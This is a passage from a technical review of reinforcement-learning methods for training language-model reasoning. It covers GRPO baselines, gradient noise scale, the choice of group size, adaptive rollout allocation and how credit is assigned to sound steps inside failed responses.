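In tests with groups of 16 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% on the 2025 AIME with the new baseline, 25.3% with GRPO, and 27.3% with OPO, an earlier method that sets one baseline per prompt and weights each response by its length. When the researchers replaced energy with length in their own baseline, training collapsed early. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, the new baseline scored 28.1% and GRPO 18.5%. These are the best scores from each run.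 Training eventually collapsed with GRPO and the other methods but stayed stable with the new baseline, even with responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

The new baseline also performed about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in ordinary reasoning and 68% fewer in reasoning with tools. Going from 32 responses to 4 would save 87.5% of the tokens if nothing else changed, so the smaller groups must have needed more prompts or longer responses to perform as well.

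### Is the token baseline really optimal?

The exact variance-minimizing baseline depends on the products $u_k\cdot u_t$ for every pair of tokens, which would take far too much computation. Li and colleagues assume that these products are positive, meaning that the gradients of different tokens in a response point in broadly similar directions. Taken literally, this assumption contradicts the identity behind the linear limit. For any pair of positions, the products average zero over the model's own responses, so positive products in some responses must be offset by negative ones in others. Their average can be positive only when they are weighted by the reward.

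As evidence for their assumption, the researchers report that weighting by the energy of the current token alone worked less well. A simpler explanation is that the energy of a single token varies widely, from 0.0002 to 1.96 in the example above, so one surprising token can dominate the baseline. Adding up the energy of all the tokens so far smooths out this variation whether or not their gradients are aligned.

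They also assume that responses to the same prompt have similar remaining energy, which lets them ignore future tokens. But in their measurements, responses with little energy early on sometimes overtook the others later.

The practical baseline also introduces bias, because it includes the energy of the token being credited and the reward of that token's response. With four responses, this bias can be large at the start, although the researchers consider it negligible because it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Suppose three responses begin with a token that had a 99% chance and the fourth begins with one that had a 1% chance. The rare token has more than 99.9% of the group's energy at that position, so the baseline almost equals the reward of its own response, and the token's credit is close to zero whether that response succeeds or fails. The effect fades as each response accumulates energy,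 and leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove it.

The proxy is well justified for the final layer, where the model normalizes the input to a nearly constant size. For the rest of the network, the researchers assume that the same proportion holds. They also used the proxy to measure the reduction in variance, so the stable training runs and higher scores are stronger evidence that the method works than that measurement is. The scores show that the baseline is useful, but not that it is optimal.

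### Does the signal grow too?

The number of samples training needs depends on the *noise scale*, which is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its mean. If the noise scale is 1,000, averaging the gradient over about 1,000 responses gives an update with as much signal as noise.

The toy model of pluses and minuses shows how differently the noise scale can behave. The table gives it for three rules about which responses pass, with the success rate as the baseline each time:

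| A response passes if | Noise scale, 11 tokens | Noise scale, 101 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| its first token is a plus | 10 | 100 |
| most of its tokens are pluses | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| all of its tokens are pluses | about 2,000 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

The variance stays within the linear limit in every row. When only the first token matters, the other tokens add noise but no signal, so the noise scale grows in proportion to length. When the majority of tokens decides the outcome, every token provides some evidence about the same parameter, and the signal grows as fast as the noise. When a single minus makes the outcome a failure, the signal nearly disappears.

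*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyzes the first situation for agents that act over many turns. A coding agent makes a few decisive choices, such as which file to change, and spends many turns on routine work that hardly affects the outcome. Under shared credit, if the number of decisive turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the signal stays about the same and the variance grows with $T$. With a perfect critic, the routine turns get zero credit and add no noise.

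The critic's advantage, measured as the mean update divided by its standard deviation, therefore grows as $1/\sqrt\rho$, where ρ is the share of turns that are decisive. In an artificial environment where the researchers could set ρ exactly, this rule explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range of ρ, across which the advantage grows about sevenfold. The advantage is smaller if the critic is imperfect. It is also smaller if the agent's policy is nearly deterministic on routine turns, because those turns then add little noise under shared credit.

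The last row of the table resembles a problem made of many parts that must all succeed. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model solves each of $n$ parts with probability $p$, the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls as $p^{n/2}$. At $p=0.9$, going from 10 parts to 50 makes the ratio about eight times smaller, so training needs nearly 70 times as many samples. *h1* (2025) likewise derives that the squared ratio is proportional to the number of samples times the success rate. The ratio falls because of the lower success rate rather than length itself, so it needn't fall for a long response to a problem that the model solves half the time. Fu and colleagues avoid the exponential decline by rewarding each intermediate result that the model reaches.

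In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH problems and compared the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio under GRPO and under supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. This ratio, the inverse of the noise scale, is the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the gradient's variance. It was much lower for GRPO throughout training. As a result, Muon, an optimizer that enlarges weak directions in an update until they match the strong ones, drove GRPO's accuracy to nearly zero, while the more common AdamW kept improving it.

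The experiment didn't vary the length of the responses, but the researchers' formula for GRPO includes it. For $g$ responses in a large group, with success rate $p$,

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}\approx g\,T\,\frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of one token's term, and Δ is the difference in the average token term between successful and failed responses. The formula for supervised training also contains a factor of $T$, so length cancels in the comparison of the two methods.

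The formula gives longer responses a better ratio only while Δ stays the same. If a fixed number of tokens separates success from failure, Δ averages their contribution over more tokens as responses get longer, so it shrinks as $1/T$. The ratio then also falls as $1/T$, as Pernot and Retault predict. Δ can't stay constant indefinitely in any case, because the squared mean of the update can't exceed the linear limit. It must eventually shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The formula holds only while the ratio per response is small.

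The open question for language models is therefore how Δ changes with length. Answering it requires measuring the mean gradient as well as the variance, and the mean is much harder to measure. If the noise scale is 1,000, the squared norm of the noise in an average of 128 gradients is still about eight times that of the signal. One solution is to split the responses into two halves, average the gradients in each, and take the dot product of the two averages. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average the dot product equals the squared norm of the true mean.

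Researchers have measured noise scales at different horizons in control tasks, but a convincing test for language models would have to separate length from difficulty. One comparison could use problems that need increasingly long solutions but that the model solves about half the time at every length. Another could add routine work to the same problems. If doubling the length doubles the variance but leaves the squared mean unchanged, the longer solutions require twice as many responses. If it doubles both, they require no more than before. The result may also change during training, because a model produces less noise per token as it becomes more certain of its tokens.

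## How many responses per prompt are needed

The noise scale indicates how many responses an update needs in total, but not how to divide them among prompts. An update of 1,024 responses could use 16 responses to each of 64 prompts or four to each of 256. Using more responses per prompt improves the update in some ways, but it also wastes some of the responses.

A larger group gives a better estimate of the prompt's value, and so a more accurate advantage for each response. But no group size makes it possible to distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, because all its tokens share the same advantage. In the running example, an infinitely large group would put the baseline at exactly 0.4, and a bad first step in a correct response would still get an advantage of +0.6.

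### A response in its own baseline

Because GRPO's group mean includes each response's own reward, part of every reward cancels itself. Write $\psi_i$ for the sum of the token terms in response $i$, the direction that makes the whole response more likely. The group mean $\bar r$ consists of the response's own contribution, $r_i/G$, and the contributions of the others. The other responses are independent of response $i$, so their part acts as an ordinary baseline and drops out on average. This leaves

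$$\mathbb E[(r_i-\bar r)\,\psi_i]=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(r_i-\frac{r_i}{G}\Big)\psi_i\Big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\nabla_\theta p$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore half the true gradient with two responses, 88% of it with eight and 98% with 64.

The learning rate can compensate for this factor only if all groups are the same size. Otherwise, a prompt with four responses gets 75% of its proper weight and one with 32 gets 97%. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leave-one-out mean removes this bias.

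### What division by the standard deviation changes

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from a group of any size. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, and let $\bar\psi_+$ and $\bar\psi_-$ be the average directions of the correct and the wrong ones. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Without the division, each correct response gets $1-k/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$, so the average over the group is

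$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar\psi_+-\bar\psi_-)=\sigma^2(\bar\psi_+-\bar\psi_-)$$

GRPO divides this by σ, which leaves $\sigma(\bar\psi_+-\bar\psi_-)$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The update points from the wrong responses toward the correct ones, and σ scales its size. In a group of sixteen, σ is 0.5 if half the responses are correct and 0.24 if only one is. Without the division, the update would be scaled by σ², which is 0.25 and 0.06 for the same two groups, so the balanced group would get about four times the weight of the lopsided one instead of about twice.

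With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives each prompt's gradient the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that Pang and Wang found, so training maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. The weight is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 4.6 for one with a success rate of 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with results from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it.

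Small groups weaken this effect. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. With groups of two, the effect disappears. The rewards in every mixed pair have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the credits. This cancels the factor of one half that comes from including each response in its own baseline. Two-response GRPO therefore follows the true gradient of the success rate on average, for both easy and hard prompts.

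### Groups without a signal

The probability that a group provides no signal, because its responses all pass or all fail, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

A group gives no signal when all its responses get the same result. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 59% of groups would have no signal at $G=4$ responses per prompt, 44% at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. They assume that no group size would give a signal on the 11.2% of problems where all 64 attempts had the same result. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row more than half the time.

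For a fixed total number of responses, larger groups provide a better comparison on each prompt but cover many fewer prompts. With 1,024 responses to Big-Math problems, groups of eight would give about 72 groups with a signal. Groups of 64 would give only 13, even though a much smaller share of them fail to produce one.

The identity also shows how much of GRPO's large-group update a finite group achieves on average. The function $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$ curves downward, so when the group's success rate $m$ scatters around $p$, the average σ is smaller than $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A second-order expansion gives

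$$\text{share of the large-group update}\approx1-\frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

The approximation is poor for small groups on very easy or hard prompts, where groups without a signal are common. At $G=8$ and $p=5\%$, it gives 67% and the exact share is 54%. For a 95% share, the formula asks for 10 responses at even odds and 53 at a 5% success rate, while the exact numbers are 11 and 69:

| Success rate | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | Responses needed for a 95% share |
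|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 11 |
| 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 14 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 36 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 69 |

Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size gives too many responses to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to hard ones. This conclusion depends on measuring each group size by the share of GRPO's large-group update it reaches on average, and that update gives extra weight to hard prompts. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the share is $1-1/G$ at every success rate, so a hard prompt needs no more responses than an easy one to reach a given share. The share also doesn't measure how much individual updates vary around the average.

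In their simulation, the division helped with hard prompts. Starting from Big-Math's success rates, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of 6,000 prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not carry over to another. GRPO's updates are also larger at the same learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

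### Dividing a fixed number of responses

To find the best group size for a given number of responses, we need to know how it affects the error of the whole update. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked this out by rewriting the update, with leave-one-out baselines and no division by σ, as an average over all pairs of responses to a prompt:

$$\hat g=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

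Only pairs with one correct and one wrong response contribute. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and a standard theorem splits its error into uncorrelated parts. Gong and colleagues later made the result exact. With $B$ for the total number of responses, so that an update covers $B/G$ prompts, the expected squared error is

$$\frac1B\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. For a fixed total number of responses, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so this part of the error grows with $G$. The constant $c_2$ measures the scatter between responses to the same prompt, which would remain even if the prompt's value were known exactly. This part of the error depends only on the total number of responses. The last part comes from estimating the baseline from the other responses, and it shrinks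 as the group grows.

Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best group size:

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{\frac{c_3}{c_1}}$$

The total $B$ cancels, so a larger budget for each update is not by itself a reason to use larger groups. The constants depend on the model and the prompts, and they change during training.

Gong and colleagues measured them after 150 training steps, using only the last four of the models' 28 blocks to save computation. The ratio $c_3/c_1$ was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 291 for GSM8K and 507 for the harder DAPO-Math-17k. The best group sizes are therefore about 4, 18 and 24. Putting the measured ratios into the formula also shows how much a different choice would cost:

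| Group size | Extra squared error, base conversion | GSM8K | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| 8 | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| 16 | 74% | 0% | 1% |
| 32 | 188% | 2% | 0% |
| 64 | 420% | 10% | 4% |

On the two mathematics sets, any group size from 8 to 64 responses per prompt is within about 10% of the best. At $G=16$ on GSM8K, $c_2$ accounts for 90% of the error. Changing the group size can't reduce that part, so the only ways to lower it are to generate more responses in total or to assign credit better within each response.

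The calculation explains why a modest group can do almost as well as a perfect baseline. Zhou and colleagues measured the error of the update for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 arithmetic questions. With eight responses per question, the error was close to that obtained with the true value as the baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. Wei and colleagues ran tests with 4,096 responses per update. In every setting, groups of 16 gave GRPO an expected cosine with the true gradient within 0.015 of the value for the best group size.

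### Accuracy at different group sizes

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with groups of 4 to 128. On GSM8K, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 1,024 responses per update and repeated each run five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. For MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once for each combination of group size and budget:

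| Responses per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

The researchers take these results as support for the idea that the best group size doesn't depend on the budget, but the numbers hardly show a trend. In the first row, accuracy falls, rises, falls and rises again as the groups grow, which looks more like chance variation between runs than an effect of group size. With 4,096 responses per update, the accuracies for all six group sizes are within a percentage point of each other.

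Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on ten mathematics tests was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The drop at 32 is unlikely to be an effect of group size, since accuracy was higher with both 16 and 64.

Gong and colleagues' own method estimates $c_1$ and $c_3$ from a pilot sample at intervals during training and adjusts the group size accordingly. When $c_1$ is very small, its unbiased estimate can be zero or negative, and the formula would then give the largest group allowed. They add a penalty for uncertainty to discourage such jumps. The method scored 45.1% and lengthened training by 7% to 10%. Its lead of 0.7 points over groups of 64 is weak evidence on its own, given how much the other runs vary, but the method also generally did best on several smaller tasks that the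 researchers repeated five times.

All these comparisons fix the number of responses per update. A team with a fixed compute budget for the whole run must also choose how many updates to make, so *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) splits the budget into prompts per update, responses per prompt and number of updates. Differences in the number of updates may explain some apparent contradictions. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 responses per prompt on 7-billion-parameter models and found that models trained with the largest groups learned most from the same number of distinct problems. For the same amount of computation, small groups were better in short runs and large groups were better in long runs.

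In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model learning the game Snake did better with groups of 32 than with groups of 512 over 25,600 attempts, scoring 0.824 against 0.585 on the easy version. The smaller groups also allowed more updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of more updates.

### How small can a group be?

Some results suggest that two responses are enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a paper called "It Takes Two", which found that GRPO with two responses per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning tests. The explanation given is that GRPO learns more from the contrast between better and worse responses than from an accurate baseline. The pair formula supports the role of contrast, since every group's update is an average of such contrasts. But averaging the 120 pairs in a group of 16 also cancels some of the noise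 in a single pair. On GSM8K, the measured constants imply that groups of two need about 1.7 times as many responses in total to reach the same squared error as groups of 16. If accuracy is still the same, training must tolerate a good deal of gradient noise.

In other experiments, using fewer responses per prompt made training less stable or lowered accuracy. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the training objective of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated more with two responses per prompt than with four or eight. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use a search tool lost 0.9 points of accuracy when the number of responses was cut from five to three, because the three responses often all failed or all succeeded. A better baseline can make up for some of the harm from using fewer responses, as the Optimal Token Baseline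 did with four.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, offer a different reason to expect little from larger groups. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with two, four and eight responses per prompt. At regular intervals, they stacked each response's contribution to the gradient of a layer into a matrix and computed its effective rank from the singular values $s_i$:

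$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This counts roughly how many independent directions the contributions cover. It was about 2 for every group size, which suggests that responses beyond the second mostly repeat directions already present.

The credits themselves could explain part of the low effective rank. In a group of eight with one success, the correct response gets seven times as much credit as each wrong one, so the effective rank would be only 3.5 even if the responses' directions were all at right angles and equally long. Extra responses can still help when the rank is low, because they can make the estimate of the same few directions more accurate. Groups of eight learned faster than smaller ones, and the experiment didn't test larger groups.

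Mishra and colleagues see GRPO's main limitation for multi-step reasoning as its failure to assign credit within a response. Comparing many responses can in principle reveal the effect of a shared early step, such as the good first step that begins half the responses in the running example. Later steps recur much less often. After twenty choices between two options, there are about a million possible prefixes, so even a group of 64 responses will almost never contain the same prefix twice.

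Small groups also did well in classical control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot run. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tried groups of 8 to 128 episodes, with ten runs per setting, and groups of 8 were generally best. This mostly held when they compared runs after the same number of updates. But each group mixed episodes from different starting positions, which is like using GRPO to compare answers to different questions. The researchers suspect that this made the larger groups less coherent, so the result is weak evidence about how many responses to sample for one prompt.

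### Giving uncertain prompts more responses

Every method discussed so far gives each prompt in an update the same number of responses. An easy prompt may then get eight correct responses while a hard one gets eight failures. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses this example to argue for giving prompts different numbers of responses.

The formulas for the error suggest how to divide the responses. When the gradient of a single prompt is weak compared with its noise, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are nearly equal, as Gong and colleagues found in all five of their measurements. If the responses' gradient terms are also about equally large on every prompt, the variance from a prompt with $n$ responses is proportional to

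$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

The total variance is smallest when each prompt's $n-1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For example, if 32 responses are split between a prompt with a 50% success rate and one with a 5% success rate, the first should get about 22 and the second about 10. This lowers the combined variance by 13% compared with 16 each. Prompts that the model always or never solves get the minimum number of responses, and much of the saving in practice comes from them.

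This is the opposite of Bay and Yearick's advice to give hard prompts larger groups. They want each prompt's update to be close to the one a large group would give, while the variance rule minimizes the noise summed over all prompts. Under leave-one-out credit, a hard prompt adds little to that noise because most of its groups contribute nothing. Which rule is better depends on how much a team wants the model to learn from the hardest prompts.

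*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance rule in a method called VIP. Before each update, VIP uses a statistical model to predict each prompt's success rate from recent results on prompts with similar text. It then divides the budget among the prompts, giving each at least three responses. This adds about 1% to the training time.

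Adding VIP to Dr. GRPO, with an average of eight responses per prompt, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 19.0% to 23.7% but made no difference on the 2025 AIME. VIP's largest gain, from 3.4% to 9.7%, came with leave-one-out REINFORCE on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 3.4% starting point was unusually low. Dr. GRPO reached 7.9% on the same model without VIP, although with eight responses the two methods' credits differ only by a factor of 8/7. Much of the largest gain may therefore reflect chance or differences in set-up.

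Predictions can be wrong, so other methods use actual results. DAPO's dynamic sampling generates full groups for extra prompts and discards the groups without a signal. This fills the update with useful groups, but it needed 3.5 times as many responses in Bay and Yearick's simulation. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) instead uses the rewards received so far to set the number of responses for each prompt. On models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, its method used 22% fewer responses than dynamic sampling.

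*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) starts with eight responses per prompt, then divides the remaining budget among the prompts according to the chance that more responses will produce a correct answer.

Pilot-Commit, introduced in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also begins with a small trial. It samples pilot responses to three times as many prompts as the update needs, then continues only with prompts whose pilot success rate is between 12.5% and 75%. It puts off harder prompts until the next pass through the data and drops those with only correct pilot responses. The range extends closer to 0% than to 100% because a hard prompt is likely to become more informative as the model improves, while an easy one is nearly solved.

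The researchers tested Pilot-Commit on four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and counted the responses needed to reach a target accuracy. With groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit, and DAPO needed up to 4.0 times as many. With groups of 16, GRPO needed only 1 to 1.4 times as many. At that size, half of each group goes to the pilot, which covers three times as many prompts, so each Pilot-Commit update takes twice as many responses as a GRPO update. With the larger groups, it takes 1.5 times as many.

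Pilot-Commit also trains on the pilot responses used to choose which prompts to keep. A response's reward can therefore affect whether its group enters the update, which can bias the average slightly. Gong and colleagues avoid a similar problem by drawing separate samples for their pilot and for training, but this means discarding the pilot responses.

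## What happens to sound steps in failed responses

Suppose a model has to compute 12 × 15 − 38. It correctly writes 12 × 15 = 180, but then writes 180 − 38 = 152, which is wrong. The answer checker gives the response a reward of 0. If half the responses in the group succeeded, both steps get a credit of −0.5, so training on this response makes the model less likely to write the first equation, even though it is true. That equation is a *sound step*, meaning a step that is logically correct whether or not the response succeeds. Critics of shared credit often object that it punishes such steps.

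The usual reply is that the same step also appears in successful responses, which make it more likely. Here is a possible group of eight, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

| First step | Final answer | Responses | Credit of each | Total push on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 142 (right) | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 152 (wrong) | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 12 × 15 = 170 | 132 (wrong) | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

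Together, the two failures push the sound step down by 1 and the four successes push it up by 2, for a net push of +1. The false equation gets a push of −1.

The same sum works for any prefix that several responses share. Their gradient terms for the shared tokens are identical, so only the credits differ. If a set $S$ of $m$ responses begins with the prefix, the net push is

$$\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-\bar r)=m\,(\bar r_S-\bar r)$$

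where $\bar r_S$ is the mean reward of the responses in the set and $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group. In the example, the sound step gets 4/6 − 4/8, or +0.17, for each of the six responses that contain it.

### The process reward model inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, turn this sum into a theorem. They arrange a group's responses as a tree that branches wherever two responses first differ. Each stretch of tokens between branching points counts as a step, and its reward is the mean final reward of the responses that share it. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the step's credit. They prove that training on these step credits is identical to training with GRPO, because the two sets of credits have the same sum at every token position. GRPO therefore contains an implicit process reward model.

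The proof assumes that the software makes only one update per batch, so PPO-style limits on the update never apply. It also assumes that the software averages over all the tokens in the group without first dividing each response's total by its length.

The theorem is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' point that GRPO assigns no credit within a response. But when the software sums the updates from a group, a prefix that six responses share can receive a different net update than the endings do, since each ending belongs to only one response.

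How much this matters depends on how much the responses overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems and built the tree for every group. With six responses per prompt, only 12 of about 6,700 groups had no shared prefix, and with 36 responses none of about 1,100 did. But a group counts even if two responses share only their first few words. Suppose two responses that have matched so far have a 98% chance of having the same next token. About 13% of pairs would then share their first 100 tokens. A group of 36 responses contains 630 pairs, but only about one such group in forty would have any pair that shares its first 500 tokens. For long responses, the implicit process reward model probably covers little beyond the opening.

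Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in how GRPO credits shared openings. In one of their examples, three of six responses share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's mean reward of 0.33 is below the group mean of 0.42, so its credit is −0.22 after dividing by the group's standard deviation, even though it begins the best response in the group. GRPO applies that credit three times, once for each response that shares the opening. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the text up to that point.

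Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Judging by those three responses, the opening is worse than the alternatives. The multiplication also has a purpose, because an update that follows the true gradient should count a prefix in proportion to how often the model writes it. In the arithmetic example, λ-GRPO would replace the pushes of +1 and −1 with +0.17 and −0.5, which shifts weight from common openings to rare ones.

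The correction helped in small experiments. Across two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, two settings and five test sets, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain in average score was from 48.4% with GRPO to 55.8% with λ-GRPO, in a setting where GRPO had made the model worse than its 51.8% before training. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their correction only lessens the penalty on good openings.

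### When no other response shares the prefix

Once a failed response diverges from every other response in the group, its sound steps receive only the penalty. Any compensation has to come from similar steps in other responses, through shared parameters. For example, a successful response that reaches 12 × 15 = 180 after a differently worded introduction also makes the equation more likely in the failed response's context, if the model represents the two contexts similarly. Without this generalization, the update would still be correct on average, but the model would need far more samples to benefit from it.

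*TAPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train search agents that work with images, calls the penalty a bias because the credit in a failed response doesn't account for the possibility that the same step could have led to success. This is true when only failed responses are considered. In the running example, the good first step gets −0.4 in every failed response, but its average credit is +0.2 when successful responses are included.

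In fact, failed responses push in the right direction even without the successful ones. Let $\psi$ be the sum of a response's token terms and $p$ the success rate on the prompt. Successes and failures together make up all the responses, so

$$\mathbb E[R\,\psi]=\nabla_\theta\,p,\qquad \mathbb E[(1-R)\,\psi]=\nabla_\theta(1-p)=-\nabla_\theta\,p$$

With $p$ as the baseline, successful responses receive credit $1-p$ and contribute $(1-p)\nabla_\theta p$ to the average update. Failed responses receive credit $-p$ and contribute $p\,\nabla_\theta p$, which points in the same direction.

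A sound step can get negative credit in every failed response and still become more likely because of them. In the running example, the good first step begins half of all responses but only a third of the failed ones. The penalties therefore fall mostly on the bad step, which makes the good step more likely because the two probabilities sum to one. Successes contribute 0.06 of the average update of 0.10, and failures contribute the other 0.04.

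### Training on failures alone

This helps explain the results of an experiment by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained models on 7,500 MATH problems with eight responses per prompt, using only the correct responses in some runs and only the failed ones in others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on failed responses scored 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for the same model trained with GRPO. Training only on correct responses did not improve the model.

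Training a 7-billion-parameter model on correct responses raised its accuracy on the first attempt. But when both models had more than eight attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Training on failures alone improved results for any number of attempts up to 256.

Since both kinds of update point in the same direction on average, the difference must come from the limited number of samples and from making several updates with each batch. Zhu and colleagues explain it by how the updates change token probabilities. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others, including other good choices, while lowering it spreads the lost probability over the others in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

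Training on successes without a baseline also adds noise. On a problem that the model always solves, the true gradient is zero, but each update still reinforces whichever solutions the model happened to sample. Over many updates, this narrows its range of solutions. Training only on failures makes no update on such problems. Zhu and colleagues got better overall results than GRPO by keeping both kinds of response and giving the failures more weight.

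Failed responses also contain material worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses, all with wrong answers. The model improved greatly, though it scored 5% to 10% lower than one trained on the same number of correct responses. Some of the improvement probably came from copying a stronger model's habits, such as checking its work, rather than from individual sound steps.

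### Penalties that spread to correct responses

A penalty on a sound step in a failed response can also generalize to similar contexts, where it may make correct responses less likely.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for this effect in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update, starting from the original model each time, and measured how the log-likelihood of the correct responses changed. They skipped questions where the responses were all correct or all incorrect. On some questions the correct responses became only slightly more likely, and on others they became less likely. When they removed the penalties on failed responses, many of the smallest gains became several times larger.

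The smallest gains came on questions where a failed response was nearly right. For example, one question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A failed response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its final list, and answered 8 instead of 9. According to the researchers' analysis, the most damaging penalties are on tokens that the model represents similarly to tokens in the correct responses. In this case they included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were all part of sound reasoning.

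A method called NTHR estimates how much penalizing each token in a failed response would harm the group's correct responses, and reduces the penalty where the estimate is high. On models with up to 3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. The entire 2.4-point gain came from the two smallest tests, where the model solved six more problems out of 70, so the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest.

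The success rate is the total probability of all correct responses, including those the model didn't sample, so it can rise even when the sampled correct responses become less likely. Removing every penalty produced the largest likelihood gains on many questions, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.8% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for GRPO.

The danger seems greater for search agents, which send queries to a search engine and read the results before answering. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed one such agent through training. From about step 60 to step 120, its rewards rose while the likelihood of its correct responses slowly fell. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. In tests just before the collapse, single updates made correct responses less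 likely on more than half of the questions.

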